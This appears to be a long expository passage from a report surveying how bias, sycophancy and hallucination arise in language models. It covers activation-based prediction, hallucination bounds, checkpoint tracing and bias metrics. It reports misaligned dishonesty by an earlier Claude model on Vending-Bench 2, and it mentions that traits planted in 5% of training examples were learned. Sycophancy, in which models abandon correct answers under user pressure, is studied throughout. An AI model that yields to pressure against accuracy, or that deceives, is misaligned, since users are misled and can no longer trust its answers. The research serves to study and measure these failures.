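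After removing the training, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown, but it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. It finished with $2,992 at maximum effort and $5,787 at high effort, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7. The two models differ in other ways too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing the training. Still, a reviewer who had predicted the dishonesty would have found it hard to decide whether to remove the training, because it apparently also taught the model to bargain and to resist fraud.

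### Estimating the effect from activations

The most reliable way to learn what a dataset does is to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a cheaper check called Manipulating Data Features, which never changes the weights. It starts by running the training examples through the model as it stands before fine-tuning. For each layer $l$ of the network, it averages the activations at the last token of the $n$ examples:

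$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

The examiner then asks the same model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and adds the average to its activations $a^{(l)}$ while it answers:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data influence the answers. The share of answers that name the panda, for example, is the predicted rate at which the model will name it after fine-tuning.

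Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets that pass on a preference without mentioning it. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found none of these hidden preferences. The new method's predictions were close for the panda and the United Kingdom. It predicted a mild preference for Reagan, but the fine-tuned model named him almost every time. It also predicted that the model would name New York more often, but the rate fell sharply. Fine-tuning on comparison data without the hidden preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from something the datasets had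 in common.

The two close predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They don't define "best", but in their tests on unsafe answers they report the highest figure from the non-negative factors they list. A factor of zero leaves the model unchanged, so picking the highest result almost guarantees that the method predicts an increase, and it could never have predicted New York's fall. If "best" instead meant closest to the real outcome, they would have needed to know the outcome they were trying to predict in order to choose the factor.

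The predicted rate depends a good deal on the choice of factor. With 32 examples from the Reagan dataset, it is 18.8% at a factor of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model starts to produce nonsense. A fair test would choose the factor using some datasets and apply it unchanged to others, including some with no hidden preference. The published results support the narrower claim that the average activations carry some information about a preference that readers can't see.

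The method also did badly at ranking datasets by risk, which is what a reviewer with limited time would want from it. Wang and colleagues predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on two instruction datasets and two code datasets. The code datasets had the lowest predicted rates, both about 45%, but the highest actual rates, 45.4% and 47.9%.

The method's main advantage is speed. The panda prediction took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But the method requires access to activations, so it can't be used on most rented models. Every example in the preference datasets also came from a source with the hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when biased and normal examples are mixed.

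Preference data allow a more direct comparison, since each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to test which features differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers. The developer then reads the list of differences and decides which ones the model should not learn. With this comparison, developers might have anticipated the gender reversal in OLMo Instruct.

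Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety rules. Predictions made from the data are hypotheses, though, and a developer still has to train and test a model to learn how large an effect is. Even uncommon patterns can affect a model in unwanted ways. In a separate experiment, the team planted traits such as overconfidence in the training examples for 5% of prompts, and the models picked up every trait.

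### Facts seen once and hallucination

A simple count over the training data can set a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove such a limit for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Their main example is birthdays, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out a new one.

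The argument rests on an estimate due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records every sighting, the share that are of species seen only once estimates the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared there. A model that has learned how often people answer such questions will tend to give a date, which will almost always be wrong. The share of facts seen once indicates how much is missing from the data, but the model may well get those facts right.

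With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$. $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

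The proof needs several conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid.
- The training data contain no false answers.
- Training and test questions come from the same distribution.
- There is only one way to write each fact.

Real data don't meet all of these conditions. Kalai and colleagues argue that false training data, varied wording and unfamiliar questions would, if anything, raise the error rate.

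Suppose a corpus holds 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only example about that person. Then $s = 0.20$, and for a perfectly calibrated model the limit is:

$$0.2000 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18$$

The model must answer at least 18% of such questions with a wrong date. With one million examples and the same share of one-offs, this minimum drops to 7.7%. With 10,000 examples it falls below zero, so the formula is uninformative for most fine-tuning datasets.

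Calibration restricts the result further. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit its data better by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such tendency, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. In the example above, a $\delta$ of 0.18 would remove the limit entirely. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is badly calibrated. The bound therefore shows that hallucination is unavoidable only for well-calibrated base models, which have had pretraining alone. The maintenance assistant uses a post-trained model, so this conclusion does not cover it.

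Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained simple language models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, staying well below that share because miscalibration rose too.

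Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately made the models overconfident about facts they had seen, cut hallucination by up to 40%. The exact relation between facts seen only once and errors varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns chose not to derive fixed coefficients. A developer therefore can't calculate a model's hallucination rate just by counting the rare facts in its training corpus.

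The bound also doesn't cover errors about facts that a model can work out from a pattern, such as which of two numbers is larger, or errors that come from a poor grasp of the task, such as miscounting the letters in a word. It excludes false statements copied from the training data and answers that contradict a document in the prompt.

Rare facts can also be useful. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, whereas in science some guesses are better than others. In its experiments, models trained on materials science and genomics data made more correct discoveries when the data contained more facts that appeared only once. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination could therefore also make a model less able to produce true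 statements that were not in its training data.

The company that runs the maintenance assistant can't count facts in a pretraining corpus it has never seen, but it can recognise the kind of question the bound describes. The tightening torque for one bolt on one machine is close to arbitrary and may appear in only one manual in the corpus, or not at all, so a model that answers from memory will probably guess. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports having the model consult a store of facts when it answers, as the assistant does with its manuals.

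## Testing checkpoints to find when bias enters during training

A developer who can't predict a bias from the training data can still detect it as it forms by running the same test on each saved checkpoint. The results show roughly when the bias appeared, which narrows the search for a cause to the data and methods in use at that time. Studies that do this seem to disagree, with some finding that bias settles early in pretraining and others that it arrives in post-training.

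### How to run the test

1. Pick a test that even the earliest checkpoints can take, and keep its questions, wording and scoring the same throughout.
2. Run it on the untrained model, then on closely spaced checkpoints from the start of pretraining, then at wider intervals.
3. Plot the scores next to a measure of general ability, which helps to distinguish a new bias from a new ability to understand the question.
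4. Compare the last checkpoint before each new stage of training with the first one after it.
5. Repeat the run with other random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and with other data mixtures if the budget allows.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints and found several ways that bias tests can give false readings. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias, early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters. BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that always picks B will seem unbiased. The researchers relied mainly on sentence probabilities instead, which can be calculated for any checkpoint.

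Some published checkpoints don't match their labels. Yahia and colleagues left out three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B because they behaved like untrained models, unlike the checkpoints around them. They also found that post-training of OLMo 2 1B did not start from the released base model. The weights of that base model have a similarity of about zero to those of the released Instruct model, compared with 0.995 for the true starting point. Comparing the two released models therefore mixes the effect of post-training with other differences between them.

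### Stereotypes appear early in pretraining

The main test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words. One sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length:

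$$\text{score} = \frac{\#\{\,i : \ell(s_i) > \ell(a_i)\,\}}{N} \qquad \ell(x) = \frac{\log P(x)}{b(x)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the stereotyped and the contradicting sentence of pair $i$. $P(x)$ is the probability of a sentence under the model, $b(x)$ is its length in bytes, and # counts the pairs that meet the condition. These are some of the scores for OLMo 2 1B:

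| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| 130,000 steps (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| After training on example answers | 59.1% | 64.7% | 41.4% |
| Released Instruct model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

Most of the rise came in the first 7% of pretraining, and nearly two-thirds of it in the first 0.5%. After that, the overall score changed by less than two points between the stages shown, which is within the margin of error for a single score (about 2.4 points).

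The untrained model prefers the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. It has learned nothing about religion, so the low figure is presumably due to how the sentences are worded. Training raised the figure to 44.1%, a shift of 23 points towards religious stereotypes. A developer who tested only the finished model, and treated 50% as neutral as Yahia and colleagues do, would miss this shift and conclude that the model leans slightly against religious stereotypes.

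To find out where the preference comes from, Yahia and colleagues compared it with word counts in a sample of the training corpus. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two words occur together, given how common each is:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 M + \log_2(n_{uv}+1) - \log_2(n_u+1) - \log_2(n_v+1)$$

$M$ is the number of words in the sample, $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the counts of the words $u$ and $v$, and $n_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ occurs within 40 words of $v$. Suppose "lazy" occurs 20,000 times and "diligent" 5,000 times, and that "Italy" occurs near "lazy" 640 times and near "diligent" 80 times. "Italy" occurs near "lazy" eight times as often, but "lazy" is four times as common as "diligent", so its association with "Italy" is only twice as strong, a PMI difference of about 1.

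The researchers calculated this difference for each sentence pair and correlated it with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from step 2,000 onwards it was reliably positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older open model. This result is more informative than the finding that bias and language ability rise together, since a model learns many unrelated things early in training. It is still a correlation, and only training on an altered corpus could show that the word associations cause the bias.

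A model's writing can also change during post-training while its bias score stays flat. The Dolma study found that post-trained versions of an earlier OLMo model wrote about women far more often. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) helps explain how both results can hold. In its tests, post-training raised the share of female characters across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. A model can write about more women in every job and still make nurses female more often than engineers.

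### Differences between seeds and data recipes

A single training run can't show how much of a score is due to chance, so Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their random seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 pairs, so the 19-point spread is a difference of 14 pairs. The score for gender, which has 320 pairs, varied by 4.4 points.

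A developer can't avoid the problem by keeping the least biased seed. The seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, a similar benchmark, and the rankings kept changing during training.

The team also compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different data recipes. Their overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, about twice the spread between seeds, although the seed models were smaller and fewer. The recipes had few consistent effects. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A filter that kept the top 10% of documents by estimated quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

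The largest drop, from 59.2% to 52.0%, came from filtering the DCLM corpus down to a small share of documents that a classifier rated as educational. Seed variation would not easily explain a drop that large, but the StereoSet score fell by only two points. Each recipe had one seed, so most of the smaller differences could be noise. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to begin in pretraining. Their data support starting that early, but they haven't yet found a recipe that works.

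### Yielding to a cue appears later

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied how models respond to cues that should not affect their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue suggesting a wrong option, such as the user's guess, an irrelevant fact or a fabricated earlier answer from the assistant. They counted an answer as flipped if the model was right without the cue and picked the suggested wrong option with it.

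In OLMo 2 7B, cues flipped 5.3% of the answers that the base model knew. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that trains on example answers, they flipped 57.7%. In three other model families, the base model also flipped far less often than the released model. As a base model, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 pairs of prompts and resisted on 3,162. After post-training, it flipped on 5,953 and resisted on 6,733.

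Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception. Its base model flipped more often than the released one, possibly because its developers had used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Base models are also hard to test this way. When a cue argues for a wrong answer, they rarely reply with a readable answer letter, so the OLMo 2 base model produced no usable pairs for these cues.

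A flip rate combines two things: how far the cue moves the model and how strongly the model favoured its answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate them. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ over the suggested answer $x$, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion $s$ removes:

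$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x) \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \left[\log p(\hat{a}\mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)\right]$$

The suggestion can change the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 20%, a log-probability gap of 0.9. After post-training, the probabilities are 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, even though the suggestion influences both equally.

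Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from five lineages (a lineage is a base model and the later models trained from it), including OLMo 2 7B. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's, so the tendency to defer to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base did. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned strongly favoured answers about as often as weakly favoured ones, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to doubt.

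### Which post-training stage is responsible

After SFT, most open models go through preference training, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Some then receive reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

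Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute this. They ran three sycophancy tests on three model families and found that preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that it more than doubled the rate in OLMo 3 7B. Both papers tested that model, so their results can be compared directly:

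| Test of OLMo 3 7B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals of increasing strength (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
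| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The largest increase came from SFT, DPO or the final reinforcement learning, depending on the test. The stage differed even between the two tests of whether a model drops a correct answer. In one, Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that every model in their study had answered correctly, and the user mostly just insisted. In the other, the rebuttals included justifications and citations, and the model was already giving way in most cases before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

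Yang and colleagues also report that SFT checkpoints reach at least 92% of the score after preference training, but this figure overstates the role of SFT. On the opinion test, a model that agreed at random would score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so SFT accounted for only 64% of the total rise.

Retraining gives better evidence about cause. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels. Across 15 retrained models, the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the answers explained about three-quarters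 of the variation in how often the retrained models gave way.

Swapping the labels reversed the effect without changing the text or the number of examples, so preference training depends on the difference between the two answers in each pair. This also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments, which relies on their estimate that SFT exposed the models to 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did, with similar levels of sycophancy per example.

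The official version of Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. Whether preference training causes sycophancy therefore depends on which models generated the answers.

Testing the model before and after DPO immediately revealed that it wrongly gave way to users' corrections more often after training, a problem that a check of the data would have missed. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples in the OLMo 3 preference data involve a user correcting a fact, and none shows the model wrongly giving way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a further search with language-model judges and several probes also found very little. Removing the 30,000 pairs that one probe rated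 most suspicious reduced the behaviour only slightly.

### The average and the individual questions

Two checkpoints can have the same average score and still fail on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined both average scores and individual questions across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They presented a short moral account or a factual claim, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and then had the user express an opinion, object or say something neutral. The neutral remark is an essential control because OLMo 3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, changed the planted verdict 46% of the time even without pressure.

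In most lineages, models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training, but this tendency emerged at different stages. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra share of verdicts that an opposing opinion overturned rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, this share stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Post-training raised or lowered average yielding, typically by about 11 points.

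The pattern of which questions a model yields on develops later in training. Huang and Cai tried to predict each released model's pattern from its earlier checkpoints. They measured how much a checkpoint's responses to pressure reduced the error that remained after predicting from answers given without pressure. The base model's responses typically removed 3% of that error. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, those of the SFT checkpoints removed 39% to 89%, and those of checkpoints after preference training generally removed most of it. Models from the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. For example, in one account the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict on this account from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own model, which is built on the same Llama base.

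An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The models' biases were more similar when they shared a base than when they shared fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly items fall into groups, was 0.10 when the models were grouped by base and 0.03 when they were grouped by data.

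Both groupings are weak, so fine-tuning can still change many individual answers. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining data alone may not explain the similarity. The main experiment used low-rank fine-tuning, which might preserve more of the base model, though fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall profiles of bias, while Huang and Cai asked how much knowing a base model's reaction to pressure improves the prediction for each question. A base model could well pass on its overall profile of bias without determining how the fine-tuned model reacts to each question.

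### Which disagreements are real

The early rise in stereotypes and the later rise in cue-following are compatible. Yahia and colleagues compared pairs of sentences with no user present, while Gupta and colleagues measured answers to questions that had little to do with social groups. Both teams tested OLMo 2 7B, so the same model can show both rises. A developer who runs only the sentence-pair test will see flat results through post-training and miss the rise in cue-following.

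The studies disagree about how often base models give way to a user. Yao and colleagues found that they rarely did so after a plain objection, while the base models in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Huang and Cai found strong yielding in some base models and little in others. The results may differ partly because Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict themselves, and a model may favour such a verdict less than its own answer. Yang and colleagues let base models write freely and had another model judge the text, some of which was malformed. For base models, measuring answer probabilities is probably more reliable than judging conversations, but neither method closely resembles how people use a finished assistant.

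Stage names also don't reliably describe what happens in each stage. OLMo 3's training included instruction data before post-training began, and Qwen 2.5's included text written by post-trained models. A result such as "SFT causes the bias" may therefore not hold for another developer's SFT.

### What to do without checkpoints

The lender can run the whole procedure because its credit model is small and takes little compute to retrain. The lender should train the model with perhaps ten seeds and compare the approval gaps before attributing a difference of a few points to a change in the data.

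For an open-weight language model, the base and released versions are often both available. If the released model really came from that base, testing both shows whether a bias grew between them, but not at which stage. Results from a related model are a poor substitute for results from the model's own checkpoints. Huang and Cai used earlier or related models to pick the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B would yield most. They picked 90% of these questions correctly using its own checkpoint after preference training, and 50% using a sibling from the same base. Random choice would get 20%.

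The company that rents a model for its maintenance assistant can test only the finished product, but it can still measure the behaviour that matters to it. It could ask a few hundred questions with known answers in four ways: plainly, with a technician's wrong guess, with a neutral follow-up, and with an objection. It can then estimate fairly how often pressure alone overturns a correct answer by counting changes only among the answers that were right at first and subtracting those that follow the neutral remark. If the provider returns token probabilities, the company can also calculate the gap and find correct answers that a slightly more confident technician might overturn.

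The company can also ask the supplier for test results from before and after each stage of post-training, and for the names of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. If one model wrote nearly all the preferred answers, the company can often run its own sycophancy tests on that model.

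## Measuring bias in a finished model's internal associations and in its decisions

After training, an examiner can look for bias in a model's internal representations or in its decisions. Intrinsic measures test associations in the representations, such as whether "engineer" lies closer to male words than to female ones. Extrinsic measures compare decisions or errors across groups in a task, as the approval gap does for the loan model. Intrinsic measures usually take less work because they need no task, applicants or correct answers. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether intrinsic measures predict biased decisions.

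Papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" inconsistently. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, class the probabilities that a model gives to sentences as extrinsic, whereas many later papers call them intrinsic. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, point out that sampling a model's answers many times would give the same numbers as reading its token probabilities, so one test can count as either.

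### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. It works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that stand for words inside a model. To test whether embeddings link jobs to gender, an examiner takes four steps:

1. Choose two sets of target words, $X$ (stereotypically male jobs) and $Y$ (stereotypically female jobs), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ ("he", "him") and $B$ ("she", "her").
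2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each target word and each attribute word. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. For each target word, subtract its average similarity to $B$ from its average similarity to $A$.
4. Subtract the average result for $Y$ from the average for $X$, and divide by the standard deviation over all the target words.

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

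$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose "engineer" and "mechanic" score 0.10 and 0.06, while "nurse" and "secretary" score −0.08 and −0.12. The averages are 0.08 and −0.10, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.106, so the effect size $d$ is 0.18/0.106, or about 1.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes $d$ a measure of how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate rather than how far apart they are, so $d$ would still be about 1.7 if all four scores were ten times smaller.

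### The dispute over whether associations predict decisions

Researchers created WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce associations psychologists had measured in people, then started using it to judge whether a model was biased. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether it was suitable for that purpose. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText and used them to build systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). To get many levels of bias, they weakened or strengthened the stereotypes in the training text or in the finished embeddings. Each time, they measured WEAT and the gap in the system's errors.

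Measured bias in the model's internal associations and in its decisions rose together for coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For hate speech, the correlation was mostly absent and sometimes negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly for bias.

Two later papers showed that the answer depends on what each measure is applied to. Orgad and Belinkov studied models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their intrinsic measure was how easily a classifier could extract gender from a model's internal representations. Across models debiased in different ways, this measure explained 57% of the variation in one extrinsic measure when they calculated both on the biographies, but 2.5% when they calculated the intrinsic measure on WinoBias, a set of coreference sentences.

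Extrinsic measures can be just as sensitive to the test data. Orgad and Belinkov correlated each occupation's share of women in training with the gap in precision between women and men. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set but −0.80 or −0.89 on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, which reversed the apparent direction of the bias. The correlation for the gap in how often the model recognised people's true occupations hardly changed, with values of 0.78 and 0.75, because that rate, unlike precision, doesn't depend on the mix of people in the test set.

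The other paper, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), repeated the 2020 experiment. Katô and Miyao noticed that WEAT's standard word lists often tested a different stereotype from the task. For example, one list links boys with mathematics and girls with the arts, while WinoBias links men and women with jobs. They therefore took new word lists from the task's own data and made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias for each comparison. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gap in the system's performance.

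| Task and type of bias | Words taken from the task's data | WEAT's standard word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference fits WEAT well because the system has to link a job to a pronoun, which is nearly what WEAT measures. Hate speech depends on more than the presence of a hateful word. The study's design may also have contributed to the high correlations. For the left-hand column, they adjusted the embeddings using an expanded version of the same words they then used for measurement. The result shows that WEAT tracks deliberate changes to those associations, but it may track differences between ordinary embeddings less well. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system performed about 10 points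 better on stereotypical sentences.

### Evidence from current language models

Modern language models give each word a different vector in each context, so researchers have had to adapt the old tests. *BiasLens*, from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), compares internal representations of concepts. On two Gemma 2 models, its scores correlated positively with every behavioural measure it was compared with. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues used token probabilities as the intrinsic measure. They gave four models WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". For each of 40 jobs, they calculated how much more often the model chose that job when the pronoun was male, first from the probabilities and then from answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94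 or higher in every model.

That is strong evidence that prompting preserves a model's pattern of stereotypes, though the size of the bias can change a lot. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt. The prompted model's average was higher for sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person (17.1%) than for those where the grammar determined which person it referred to (2.7%).

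*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined whether models with stronger associations also make more biased decisions. It tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with wealthy families. Each model first distributed 100 probability points over possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school, given only a surname. It then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the surname changed and the evidence held fixed.

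Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions barely differed between the two groups. In five of the eight models, the difference in decisions was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, but its decisions showed the only advantage for elite surnames that was statistically significant on its own, at 0.095 standard deviations.

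Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision gap was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also contained little bias for any measure to predict. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can have a strong association without making biased decisions than that associations and decisions are unrelated.

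These results can be reconciled because Sivakumar and colleagues compared jobs within one model, while Abdullah X compared different models. An intrinsic measure may show a developer which stereotypes to test for, but a buyer who wants the model with the fairest decisions has to test the models' decisions.

### Counterfactual pairs

The usual way to test decisions is to write each case twice, changing only one attribute. If the decision changes systematically, the attribute (or something else the edit changed) is the cause. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matching résumés under different names.

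Suppose the lender is considering a language model to screen written loan applications. The lender takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B.

| | Approved with name B | Refused with name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with name A** | 620 | 45 |
| **Refused with name A** | 25 | 310 |

The approval rate is 66.5% with name A and 64.5% with name B. Only the 70 pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. If the name made no difference, about half of them should favour each group. McNemar's test compares the two counts, $b = 45$ and $c = 25$:

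$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{70} = 5.7$$

A value this high would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. If the lender had given the two names to separate sets of 1,000 applicants and found the same approval rates, the interval would run from −2.2 to 6.2 points, and the lender could not have ruled out chance. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, which are much larger than the effect of a name.

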